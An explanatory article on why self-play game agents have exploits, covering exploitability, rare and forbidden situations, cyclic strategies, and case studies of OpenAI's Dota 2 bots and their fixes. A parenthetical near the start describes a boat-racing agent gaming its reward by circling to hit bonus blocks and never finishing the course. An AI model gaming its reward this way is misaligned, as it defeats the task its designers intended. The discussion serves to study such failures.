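# Why exploits are expected while game-playing AI agents are being developed

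## What an exploit is and why self-play training leaves gaps

Game-playing AI agents are programs that choose moves in games such as chess, Go, poker or StarCraft II. Many of the strongest learned by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, and a few have beaten world champions. Agents about that strong have also lost to odd tricks that would not fool an amateur. An *exploit* is a way of playing that reliably beats a particular agent because of a weakness in it.

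Developers mostly find exploits while they are still building the agent, and they can usually fix them by changing the training. Sometimes, though, an exploit keeps coming back in new forms after each fix. Whether an exploit is an ordinary by-product of unfinished training or evidence of a deeper fault depends a good deal on how the weakness arose, which in turn depends on how these agents learn.

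### Agents, policies and self-play

An agent's *policy* is the rule it follows to choose actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from everything the agent has observed so far to a probability for each possible action. In the paper's agent for the team video game Dota 2, this function is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers. *Reinforcement learning* sets those numbers by trial and error. The agent plays and receives rewards for winning or for smaller successes along the way, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely.

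In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is about the purest example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play, given only the rules. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. After each game, the training algorithm adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its suggestions closer to the moves that the search ranked highest. The updated network then plays both sides of the next games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion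 program, after four hours of training on some 5,000 specialised processors.

Self-play is appealing because nobody has to collect human games and the opponent is always about as good as the agent. But most of its problems arise because more or less the same player is on both sides of every game.

(A note on the word. People also talk of an agent "exploiting" a game, which is something else. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an agent for the boat-racing game Coast Runners whose designers gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks and did not complete the course. That agent found a *loophole* in its reward. With an exploit, someone else finds a weakness in the agent. The causes differ too: a loophole comes from a badly specified task, whereas an agent with a perfectly good reward,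 one point for a win and nothing else, can still be wide open to exploits.)

### Putting a number on it

*Exploitability* measures how much the best possible opponent gains against a policy that stays fixed. Take a two-player game that is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) and symmetric (both players have the same options and payoffs). Freeze a policy π, and write u(π′, π) for the average payoff to an opponent who plays π′ against it. Then

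exploitability(π) = the maximum of u(π′, π) over all possible π′.

The π′ that reaches the maximum is the *best response*. For asymmetric games, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) also subtracts what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. That amount is zero in a symmetric zero-sum game. Exploitability can't be negative in such a game, because an opponent can always copy π and break even on average. If it is zero, two copies of π form a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

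Rock-paper-scissors illustrates this. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each row of the table is for one fixed policy and lists an opponent's score per game for each reply.

| Frozen policy | Reply: rock | Reply: paper | Reply: scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

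In the middle row, paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A lean towards rock is enough to let the opponent win on average. An exploit need not be good play, because it only has to work against one frozen agent. Always playing paper is the best reply here, but it is a terrible policy in general, with an exploitability of 1.

Finding an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls this barely feasible for two-player limit poker, which has roughly 10^14 decision points. The no-limit version has about 10^160, far too many for an exact calculation. The paper instead fixes one player's strategy, which turns the game into a single-player problem, and uses reinforcement learning to search for a good reply. Whatever that reply wins is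 a lower bound on the true exploitability, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out.

Because the method gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, failing to find an exploit doesn't show that none exists. Timbers and colleagues tried their method on a chess agent at different stages of its training, and it found an exploit against an early version but none against later ones. They did not conclude that the later versions were sound, because they suspected that their attacker, starting from scratch, had never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

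Exploitability also can't always distinguish a strong player from a weak one. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player that loses to one particularly clever line with a player that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is better at chess. The difficulty of finding the exploit is therefore also relevant, for instance how much training the attacker needed.

### Why a high win rate can hide a weakness

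An agent's average performance depends on which opponents it plays. Suppose that in a population of rock-paper-scissors players, 70% always play scissors, 20% always play rock and 10% always play paper. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing rock scores an average of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per game against them, which is the best possible result. Choosing each move with probability one third scores an average of 0. A tournament against this population would therefore rank the most exploitable policy first and the unexploitable one well below it. If the whole population switched to paper, always playing rock would average −1. Worst-case performance is an agent's lowest average score against any possible opponent, including those nobody has met.

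Testing against an excellent opponent doesn't solve this problem either, at least in poker. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game used for research, and matched it against a nearly unexploitable policy, which won about 0.72 per game. A best response would have won about 2.39, so the match revealed about 30% of the agent's weakness. An equilibrium policy protects itself but makes no special effort to punish mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move a third of the time only ties on average against someone who always plays rock. The poker agent was also very slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random, which no ordinary match result would have suggested. Similarly, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (September 2026) uses an exact worst-case opponent because tests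 against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents.

### Training visits what its own players do

Self-play pits an agent against an opponent that is trying to win, so training removes some exploits. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and that exploits that are easy to discover tend to come up in training, where the agent learns to deal with them. But real training has finite games and imperfect learning, so the exploits it fails to reach remain.

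A game's *strategy space* is the set of all ways it could be played, and self-play training can't reach much of it. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). Training samples only the part of this space that the agent and its copies happen to play in. Regions that training games never or almost never reach are *unvisited*, and there the agent relies on whatever it can carry over from elsewhere.

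**An illustration, with invented numbers.** Suppose a certain situation arises in self-play once in a billion games, and the developers train on ten million. The expected number of visits is

10,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000,000) = 0.01,

so there is about a 1% chance that training touches the situation even once. For scale, *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts AlphaZero's chess training at about 44 million games, which would raise the figure to 0.044. Now suppose instead that a hard-coded rule forbids the only move that leads to the situation. Its probability is zero, and zero times any number of games is zero. Longer training helps slowly with the rare situation and does nothing at all for the forbidden one.

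A "once in a billion" situation is rare in self-play because of how the agent itself plays. An opponent who wants to reach it may be able to do so in the first game, so its rarity in training doesn't protect the agent.

Strong agents can play well in situations they never visited in training. Almost every middle-game position in Go is new to the player, but strong agents handle most of them well because they resemble positions from training. The danger is in situations that differ in kind from anything the agent has trained on. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the company's early bot as liable to be "confused in situations very different from what it's seen".

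AlphaZero-style training has a version of this problem. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, observe that every training game starts from the opening position, and that the program samples its moves at random only for the first few turns, then plays whichever move its search visited most. As a result, positions deep in the game vary little. When they started many of the training games from an archive of earlier positions instead, the agents learned more from the same amount of training in Connect Four and in Go on a small 9×9 board.

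Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, went further and restarted games from positions that the agent had misjudged. They score a position by the average squared gap between the agent's evaluations, from that point to the end, and the actual result. Then they took a 9×9 Go agent that had nearly stopped improving and trained it for 40 more rounds. Its win rate against the strong open-source program KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. Ordinary self-play produced no improvement over the same stretch, and neither did restarts from positions picked without regard to error. So the agent still had mistakes to correct, and more games of the usual kind were not correcting them. (This is a win rate against one opponent, so it is evidence about average strength and only weak evidence about the worst case.)

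Later training can also overwrite what an agent learned from a situation it visited earlier. When Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their own AlphaZero-style Go agent, the attacker won by filling nearly the whole board before passing. Once both sides had passed, the computer scoring, which does not remove doomed stones as human players would, gave the attacker the game. Until the end, the agent's network had rated the position a certain win for the agent. The researchers' best guess is that the agent had seen such boards only at the very start of its training, when it still played almost at random, and had since forgotten that such positions lose.

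### Beating yourself is not beating everyone

Self-play could fail to make progress even if training visited every relevant situation. Each round of self-play looks for a new agent that beats the latest one, and developers assume that the new agent also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) spells out this assumption. It holds if the game is *transitive*, meaning, roughly, that each agent has a single skill rating and the higher rating wins. It fails if strategies beat each other in a circle.

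Rock-paper-scissors is again the simplest case. An agent that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one, but after three steps the agent is back where it began. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes the company's StarCraft II agent, treats this kind of forgetting as the most salient drawback of self-play. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists forgetting and overfitting to a single opponent as the problems self-play is famous for.

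Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this type splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, so the practical question is how much of each a game contains. They also warn that a cycle can be invisible, since someone who has only seen rock and paper will conclude that paper is simply better.

Czarnecki and colleagues tried to map where the cycles are. They first prove that long games must contain enormous ones. In Go, two players could spend the opening placing stones on their own halves of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. With 180 points to fill, the order can carry about 1,000 bits. Each player then knows who the other is and can win or lose on purpose, following a list of who should beat whom. The list can specify any set of results, including a circle, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.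 These strategies are weak and nobody would play them, so the proof leaves open whether cycles matter among sensible players.

For that they ran experiments on nine games. They sampled agents of varying strength, about 1,000 per game in most cases, and recorded who beat whom. The results suggested the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling at that level. The top is narrow among very bad players, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of human games from two online chess servers.

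The shape affects how large a population training needs. In the same experiments, Czarnecki and colleagues used a simple learning procedure in which each new agent had to beat a whole population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies. Above a critical size, which varied by game, training reached the strongest strategy in almost every case. This is the reasoning behind keeping a pool of old opponents, and behind DeepMind's *league* for StarCraft II, a pool that also includes *exploiters*, agents trained to expose the weaknesses of particular other agents by beating them. But training against old opponents can also produce a weaker agent. In the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports a win rate of 88.7% for an agent that trained against its past versions and 90.1% for one that trained only against its current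 self. The suggested reason is that older opponents dilute the learning signal when the training budget is limited.

If the spinning top really narrows, very strong agents should be fairly safe from cycles, but Wang and colleagues found an exception. Their attackers beat KataGo, which beats human professionals, yet most amateurs beat the attackers. The two findings can be reconciled because Czarnecki and colleagues sampled mostly general-purpose players. Such a sample is very unlikely to include a strategy that is hopeless against everyone except one particular champion, since finding one takes a deliberate search. The spinning top is therefore probably a decent guide to how an agent will fare against opponents it meets by chance, but not against one that has studied it.

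### What the designers left out

Developers introduce the remaining gaps themselves, usually for good reasons. Berner and colleagues describe their practice as "starting simple and adding complexity piece by piece". A smaller game is quicker to learn, and a few lines of hand-written code can replace a skill the network would take a long time to learn. A limit or behaviour that designers set, rather than one the network learns, is a *hard-coded restriction*. For instance, OpenAI's 2017 one-on-one Dota 2 bot could choose only from a whitelist of a few dozen item purchases.

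When a restriction forbids something during self-play, the agent never does it and, because its opponent is a copy, never faces it either. This is the zero in the illustration above. How much this gap matters depends on whether the opponent in a match is also restricted. If the match rules hold both sides to the simplified game, the gap is harmless until the developers lift the restriction. If only the agent is restricted, a human opponent can create situations that the agent never encountered in training.

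### The development loop

Put these together and it would be surprising if a half-finished agent had no exploits. Developers work on that assumption, and the routine looks roughly like this:

1. Train the agent, often on a simplified game.
2. Test it against unfamiliar opponents, such as professionals, the public, or a program whose only goal is to beat it.
3. Diagnose the gap behind any suspicious loss.
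4. Change the training so that it covers the gap, or remove the restriction that caused it.
5. Retrain.
6. Retest.

The right remedy depends on what caused the gap. If training rarely reached a situation, developers can start games there, or use *randomisation*, which varies the conditions of training games so that the agent meets more kinds of situation. If the agent keeps cycling through the same strategies, it needs a wider set of opponents. If a hard-coded rule kept the agent out of a situation, more training will not help until developers remove the rule. Developers can also target a known exploit directly through *adversarial training*, in which the agent practises on games or positions where that exploit is under way.

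Retesting is the easiest step to do badly. If the old exploit no longer works, the agent has learned to handle that exploit, and possibly nothing more general. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defence on Go agents. Some stopped the attacks that were already public, but none held up against newly trained attackers. The retest therefore needs an opponent who is free to look for new exploits. It should also include the old ones, because an agent can forget a fix just as it can forget how to beat earlier versions of itself.

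## The one-on-one Dota 2 bot of 2017: what players exploited and what was fixed

Dota 2 is normally a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, a *hero*. Computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march along set paths, or *lanes*, towards the enemy base, and towers guard the way. The one-on-one version takes place in the middle lane. Under the rules of a professional tournament that spring (GosuGamers, 2017), a player wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying one tower. Both players must use the same hero, Shadow Fiend, whose main weapon is the *raze*, a spell that strikes the ground at a set distance in front of him. Players earn gold by landing the last hit on enemy creeps and spend it on items. They see only the area around their own units. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot* pointed out that OpenAI's bot could play only Shadow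 Fiend against Shadow Fiend.

OpenAI trained the bot mostly by self-play, rewarding it for winning and for simpler things such as health and last hits. The team also added what OpenAI calls small amounts of "coaching". This included the whitelist of *item builds*, which are plans for what to buy. The bot practised with builds from the list, and the developers picked one for real matches.

The other part was the *creep block*, an opening manoeuvre in which a player keeps stepping in front of his own creeps to slow them down. A good block makes the two sides' creeps meet where the blocker has the high ground. Ranged units attacking uphill miss a quarter of the time, according to a beginners' guide from the esports organisation Dignitas. OpenAI trained the block separately because it happens before the opponent appears. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*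 (2017), OpenAI's Greg Brockman says he began by training a network to imitate recorded expert games. At first it copied the zigzag walk of a creep block even when there were no creeps to block. A colleague then refined it with reinforcement learning until it blocked better than anyone they had seen.

The whitelist was the riskier of the two because it restricted only the bot and its training copies. OpenAI's matches against people followed standard tournament rules, so a human could use a build that wasn't on the list.

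### Randomisation, before the tournament

The project's first learning agent played a much smaller game than Dota 2. *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (Peng, 2018) describes a circular island on which the agent had to approach and kill an enemy hero without dying. By March 2017 it could beat other bots at this game, but human players confused it. OpenAI's Jonathan Raiman told Peng that people moved along different paths from the ones the agent had learned to predict.

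The team responded by randomising the training games. In the post introducing its later five-player system, OpenAI (2018) says it varied properties including health, speed and starting level, and did so only during training. Peng adds that heroes sometimes couldn't walk. After this the agent began to beat humans.

This might work because it exposes the agent to a wider range of situations. A copy of the agent with normal health and speed always approaches in much the same way, but one whose hero is slow or gets stuck for a moment arrives late or at an odd angle, and the opposing copy has to respond. None of these games imitates human play, but together they make a human's odd path more likely to fall within the range the agent has seen. OpenAI's robotics team was using a similar technique at the time, varying a simulation so that what a robot learned there would carry over to the physical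 world.

The same thing happened with the one-on-one bot. A test player was beating it consistently, then started to lose after the developers increased the randomisation. This suggests that the randomisation helped but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI gives no scores for either episode and the bot was improving quickly for other reasons. In May, a tester with a matchmaking rating of 1,500 (about 15% of players rate lower) felt he was improving faster than the bot. On July 8 it narrowly won for the first time against a semi-professional rated 7,500, a level that 99.99% of players never reach. OpenAI credits that rise to every part of the system, from new input data to more computing power, so randomisation probably doesn't explain all of the test player's decline.

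### Monday: the early wand

In August 2017 OpenAI took the bot to The International, Dota 2's annual world championship, in Seattle for an exhibition match against Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion. In the days before the match, the bot played other professionals in private.

| Day | Opponents (bot's wins first) | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 7 | Blitz 3–0, Pajkatt 2–1, CC&C 3–0 | Overnight, added an early-wand build to the training whitelist |
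| Tuesday, August 8 | Commentators and other lower-ranked players | Restarted training at 11 a.m. |
| Wednesday, August 9 | Arteezy 10–0 | Joined two versions of the bot together, then replaced them with a retrained one |
| Thursday, August 10 | SumaiL 6–0 | Updated the creep block and trained for longer |
| Friday, August 11 | Dendi 2–0 | Trained for longer |

Pajkatt lost his first two games and won the third by buying a *magic wand* unusually early. The wand gains a charge whenever a visible enemy nearby uses an ability, and its owner can use all the charges at once to recover health and mana, the resource used to cast spells. Dota Coach's *Magic Wand* gives present-day figures of 15 health per charge and a maximum of 20 charges, so a full wand restores 300 health instantly. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight and healed himself in the middle of it.

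The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had learned this in games where nobody had an early wand, because no build on the whitelist included one. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the team, says in the Y Combinator interview that Pajkatt had stored up more wand charges than the bot had ever seen. Brockman thought Pajkatt had sensed this and was testing it, as if to say "I wonder what happens if I push on this axis".

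Since the whitelist had caused the gap, the remedy was small. Sidor explains that in each training game the program picks a build at random, so the team only had to give the early-wand build some probability of coming up. For a sense of scale, suppose the list had 30 builds, all equally likely, with the wand build among them. Then the opponent would have an early wand in 1/30 of training games, about 3%, and at least one of the two players would have one in

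1 − (29/30)² ≈ 6.6%

of them. In a million games that makes about 66,000 with an early wand in play, where before there were none. (OpenAI has not published the real probabilities.) Nobody had to tell the bot what a wand does or how to fight someone who has one. It learned that from the games.

The team normally trained the bot from scratch for up to two weeks, but Dendi's match was four days away, so they added the change to a training run that was already under way. Two people checked every change until six in the morning, because a mistake would have left no time to start again. The team had also noticed on Monday that the bot's input data did not include when an opponent was teleporting away, which any human can see. Sidor talks about making several changes that night, so the wand build was probably not the only difference between Monday's bot and the next version.

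There is only indirect evidence that the fix worked. Neither OpenAI's post nor the interview mentions a rematch with Pajkatt, which would have been the obvious test, but over the next few days stronger players, who could have bought the same item, failed to win with it. They may well have known about the exploit, since Brockman had heard that the professionals spent four hours on Monday night talking about the bot.

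### Wednesday: a flaw that wasn't quite one

At one o'clock on Wednesday, the team learned that Arteezy, one of the best players in the world, would arrive at four. They asked their semi-professional tester to try the latest version of the bot. He said it was completely broken because it took a lot of damage during the first wave of creeps for no apparent benefit. He ran in to kill it, to show how easy it was to punish, but he lost five times before he worked out how to beat it.

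The bot had learned to bait its opponent into attacking by looking weak in the first wave, and then to turn and win the fight. Brockman calls this a bad strategy against a really good player, but it had evidently worked against the copies the bot trained with. The bot had found an exploit in its own population of players through self-play and was relying on it for the moment, which looks like one step in a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

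The developers considered going back to the older training run. Someone argued for letting the new one continue, because the copies would learn not to take the bait and baiting would stop working. But they still needed a bot by four o'clock, when Arteezy was due. Monday's bot handled the first wave well and the new one was much better after that, so a team member wrote code to switch between them after the first wave. He finished with 20 minutes to spare. Nobody was sure what would happen at the switch, so Sidor stood next to Arteezy and tried to distract him at that moment in case the bot did something silly.

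The combined bot beat Arteezy three times. By then the new version had trained for another three hours, and the tester thought its play in the first wave looked fixed. Arteezy also played the new version and kept losing. OpenAI says further self-play fixed the issue because the bot had learned to counter baiting.

Monday's and Wednesday's problems looked similar because in each case a strong human player could point to something the bot did badly. More self-play would not have fixed Monday's problem, but it was the right response to Wednesday's because the copies could already make both the baiting moves and the moves that countered them, so they could learn one from the other. The team seems to have been somewhat lucky that this happened so quickly, and they had considered giving up on the run only hours earlier.

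### Thursday and Friday: a rule the designers didn't know

Arteezy and his coach both expected SumaiL, a leading one-on-one player, to work out how to beat the bot. On Thursday SumaiL lost 6–0 (Brockman later remembered it as 5–0) and called the bot unbeatable. He then went 2–1 against Wednesday's version, which had beaten Arteezy ten times in a row. Both the extra day of training and the change of opponent had made a real difference.

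SumaiL also noticed that the bot cast razes from places where he could not see it. It did this because a wand gains no charge from a spell cast out of its owner's sight, a rule that appears in the change log on the Dota 2 Wiki but that the bot's designers had not known about. By staying hidden, the bot could do damage without giving the enemy charges to heal with.

By Thursday the bot could partly neutralise the item that had beaten it on Monday. It may have learned to deny the wand charges because the opponent in some training games now carried one early. OpenAI doesn't draw that connection, and the habit could also have come from builds that included a wand later in the game. Either way, the designers' ignorance of the rule did no harm, because the rule was part of the game the bot practised in. The bot lost on Monday because it met a situation missing from its practice games. Human players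 can use the same rule, so denying the wand charges was ordinary good play and hardly a loophole.

Dendi lost his first game on the main stage in about ten minutes, resigned the second and declined a third, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI bot crushes top players at Dota 2 tournament*. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), published that night, called the bot "undefeated against many top professionals", which was true but left out its loss to Pajkatt. Friday's version won 60% of its games against Thursday's. Both this result and the skill rating the team tracked all summer compared bots with each other, so neither would reveal a weakness that all the versions shared.

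### A thousand games against the public

OpenAI also set up the bot at an event at The International, on about 50 computers by Sidor's recollection, and people played over 1,000 games against it, trying to beat it by any means they liked. OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three kinds but did not publish how often each one worked. It also did not explain why the bot had not learned to counter them in training, so the explanations below are inferences.

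**Creep pulling.** The player walked past the bot's outer towers to the spot where its creeps appear and got them to chase him. He repeated this with each new wave until dozens of creeps were following him around the map. Meanwhile, his own creeps could keep wearing down a tower until it fell, which wins the game. This probably didn't break the rules in any ordinary sense. The tournament rules that GosuGamers lists forbid changing the creeps' direction except with one's own hero, and these players used their own heroes.

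Unlike the early wand, creep pulling was always available to the bot's copies, but probably nothing encouraged them to start. A copy that went behind enemy towers would miss last hits and their rewards, and would have to keep pulling creeps for a long time before a tower fell. Berner and colleagues note in their paper on the five-player system that the longer the exact series of actions a reward requires, the less likely an agent is to explore it. If no copy ever pulled creeps, the bot would have had no practice responding to the tactic.

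**Orb of venom with wind lace.** Wind lace makes a hero faster, and orb of venom slows the enemies he hits. A player who bought both at the start could outrun the bot at level 1 and get a quick first kill, though he still had to use that head start to get a second. This looks like the wand problem over again. The combination was probably missing from the whitelist, in which case the bot had never met an opponent it couldn't outrun that early. (Randomised speeds should have produced some fast opponents, but evidently not enough of them, or not ones that could also slow it down.)

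**Level 1 razes.** Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in quick succession. This took a lot of skill, and it is the hardest of the three exploits to explain. The bot's reaction time was 67 milliseconds, far faster than a person's, so the copies it trained against should have been capable of the same attack. They may have seldom tried it, because a missed raze wastes mana and the attack is only worthwhile when nearly every raze lands. Alternatively, the order in which the bot learned its spells may have been hard-coded and not have favoured razes at level 1. OpenAI did hard-code that order in the five-player system, but it doesn't say whether the one-on-one bot worked the same way.

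Other odd ideas failed. A player called SirActionSlacks tried to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, the animals that carry items to a hero, but it made no difference. How strange a trick seemed to people was therefore a poor guide to whether it would work.

Sidor says the developers had expected players to find exploits, since a bot can only learn what its training environment lets it learn. Brockman describes finding exploits and fixing them with small tweaks as a large part of the job. OpenAI (2019) also says the company had known that clever strategies could beat the one-on-one bot.

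Andreas Theodorou, a games AI researcher quoted in The Verge's article *Did Elon Musk’s AI champ destroy humans at video games?*, said the strategies that beat the bot wouldn't have fazed a human and that the bot didn't look flexible enough. Brockman replied that once the bot had learned these strategies, they wouldn't work on it again.

Human players can be surprised by new tricks too. That same week, the professional player Arteezy was winning a game against OpenAI's semi-professional tester when the tester caught him out with a manoeuvre learned from playing the bot. Arteezy later recognised it as something another professional had once done to him. But a person can start adjusting to a new trick by the next game, while the bot needed developers to notice the trick, add it to the training games and let the training run.

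Players could also beat the bot by matching its skill rather than exploiting it. In the months after the tournament many professionals practised against it, and the best of them won perhaps 20 or 30% of his games, by Brockman's and Sidor's rough estimates. When asked whether that player was finding strategies to exploit, Sidor said no, and explained that after hundreds of games the player had become essentially as good as the bot at its own style of play. Losing to a trail of creeps shows a gap in the bot's training, but losing a quarter of its games to a player that skilled does not.

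### Why OpenAI left it there

OpenAI wrote that fixing the three exploits would be similar to fixing the Pajkatt bug. It did not say that it had fixed them, and by then the team was turning to the five-player game. The comparison is convincing for orb of venom and wind lace, where the developers could have added another build to the list. It is less convincing for creep pulling, because there was no list of permitted strategies to add it to. The developers would have had to get it into training some other way, perhaps by rewarding one of the copies for doing it. Whether the comparison holds for the razes depends on which explanation is right.

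According to the same passage, in the five-player game "such issues aren't exploits at all". This is a reasonable description of how the two games differ. One-on-one play is narrow enough that most opponents do roughly what the bot's copies do, and someone who leaves the lane to lead creeps around the map is doing something bizarre. With ten players on the map, leaving the lane, turning up unexpectedly and buying unusual items to get an early kill are all normal parts of the game. Sidor goes further and calls five-on-five "one giant exploit".

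A developer can add a missing build to a list of a few dozen after each loss, but waiting for players like Pajkatt to find each gap was no longer practical in the five-player game. Dota 2 had more than 100 heroes, and even 100 heroes allow about 2 × 10^15 ways to pick two opposing teams of five, not counting item choices. The five-player system avoided most of these combinations by supporting only a small pool of heroes. OpenAI concluded that it would need a system able to handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen".

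## OpenAI Five: removing game restrictions and scripted behaviour

OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2 as a team of five, started out on a much simplified version of the game. When it played human teams at an internal event on June 6, 2018, both sides had to use the same five heroes. The rules also banned turning invisible, placing *wards* (items that let a team see a distant part of the map) and fighting Roshan, a powerful monster whose killers collect valuable rewards. The agent won all four games. According to *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*, many Dota players were unimpressed and thought rules like these amounted to cheating.

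These were *match rules*, so they applied to the human team too. OpenAI Five also relied on *scripts*, hand-written code that made certain decisions for the agent, such as what to buy, while its human opponents decided for themselves. Berner and colleagues explain that most of the scripts were left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. The team gave it control of more actions over time. Each handover raised the level the agent could eventually reach, but it took engineering work and could disrupt what the agent had already learned.

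The July changes below come from an OpenAI announcement. The exact dates are when the training changed, according to Berner and colleagues.

| Restriction | June 2018 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | Both teams play the same five | July 2018: a pool of 18; 17 by April 2019 |
| Wards, Roshan, invisibility | Off limits | July 2018: allowed |
| Couriers | Five per team, invulnerable | August 18, 2018: one per team, which enemies can kill |
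| Bottle (a refillable healing item) | Off limits | October 12, 2018: allowed |
| Divine Rapier (a very powerful weapon) | Off limits | November 28, 2018: allowed |
| Buyback (paying to revive a dead hero at once) | Scripted | December 14, 2018: the network takes over |
| Items that let a player control several units | Off limits | Stayed off limits |
| Item purchases, order of ability upgrades, choice of which items to keep ready, courier control | Scripted | Stayed scripted |

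The developers added each part of the game when they had built support for it, rather than in an order planned to teach the agent. They left out the items in the second-to-last row because controlling several units at once would have complicated the system. They added wards and Roshan early because so many people had said they mattered. Many commenters had expected those additions to take another year.

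Removing a game restriction only lets the agent start practising with what had been excluded. On August 5, OpenAI Five won two games out of three against a team of very strong players, most of them current or former professionals, at an event OpenAI called the Benchmark. The agent had been playing with wards and invisibility for only weeks, and it was still weak at both. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes the humans turning invisible to escape fights, with little resistance, and the agent placing wards where they were no use.

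### Five couriers

In the normal game at that time, each team shared one courier to bring items from the shop, and the enemy could kill it. In OpenAI's matches up to mid-August 2018, every hero had its own invulnerable courier. Teams could have used these couriers to scout or absorb attacks without losing them, so OpenAI added a rule forbidding both uses.

Less obviously, the couriers also let the agent play more aggressively. A hero who is low on health normally has to leave an attack to heal. With five couriers constantly delivering healing items, OpenAI Five's heroes could stay and keep pushing towards the enemy base. *The International 2018* (OpenAI, 2018) attributes the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to this supply. The style was sensible in the game the agent had trained on, which differed slightly from standard Dota 2.

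OpenAI switched the training to a single, mortal courier on August 18, four days before the agent's first match at The International in Vancouver. OpenAI expected the switch to make the agent temporarily worse, but made it because the Dota community had said clearly that games with one courier would be more exciting. The agent then lost twice, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming in 52 minutes and to a group of Chinese stars in 45. Both games were fairly even for the first 20 to 35 minutes.

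Six days after the switch, OpenAI said that it didn't think the courier change was responsible, and that the agent needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of "the last pieces of scripted logic".

There is some evidence against OpenAI's view. *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* reports that the transition degraded performance, and quotes OpenAI's Susan Zhang as saying that the team didn't have time to let the agent train properly. The training log that Berner and colleagues published gives an idea of how little practice it had. By August 26, after the tournament was over, the run had completed 91,471 training iterations, of which

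91,471 − 84,432 = 7,039

came after the courier change. That is under 8%. People watching could see a difference too. In notes on the paiN game by the pseudonymous writer gwern, the researcher Mike Cook comments that the agent seemed less aggressive than before and went for Roshan twice, even at the cost of part of its base.

But the courier was only one of several differences from the Benchmark. The opponents in Vancouver were much better, and a third party chose the heroes. In its two Benchmark wins, the agent had picked its own heroes, using its network's estimate of the chance of winning with each possible line-up. The network's estimates before those games were 95% and 76%. In the third game, the audience deliberately gave the agent a bad line-up, the estimate was 2.9%, and the agent lost. In an interview for The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*,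 Greg Brockman named the strength of the opponents first, then the lifted restrictions, including the line-ups and the healing. He said OpenAI had gone into the tournament expecting a 30 to 40% chance of winning.

The best evidence for OpenAI's view comes from a private match on August 9, which Berner and colleagues list in an appendix. The agent played Team Secret, a leading professional team, with five invulnerable couriers and heroes it chose itself. It won the first game in 17 minutes and lost the next two. So a top team could already beat the agent when it had both advantages it later lost in Vancouver. On October 5, the agent beat another professional team, Team Lithium, 3–0 with a single courier, and two of those games used the line-ups from The International. By then it had a bigger network and six more weeks of training.

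The switch from five couriers probably hurt the agent in August, but it would have been an underdog even with them. More training under the new rule seems to have undone any harm.

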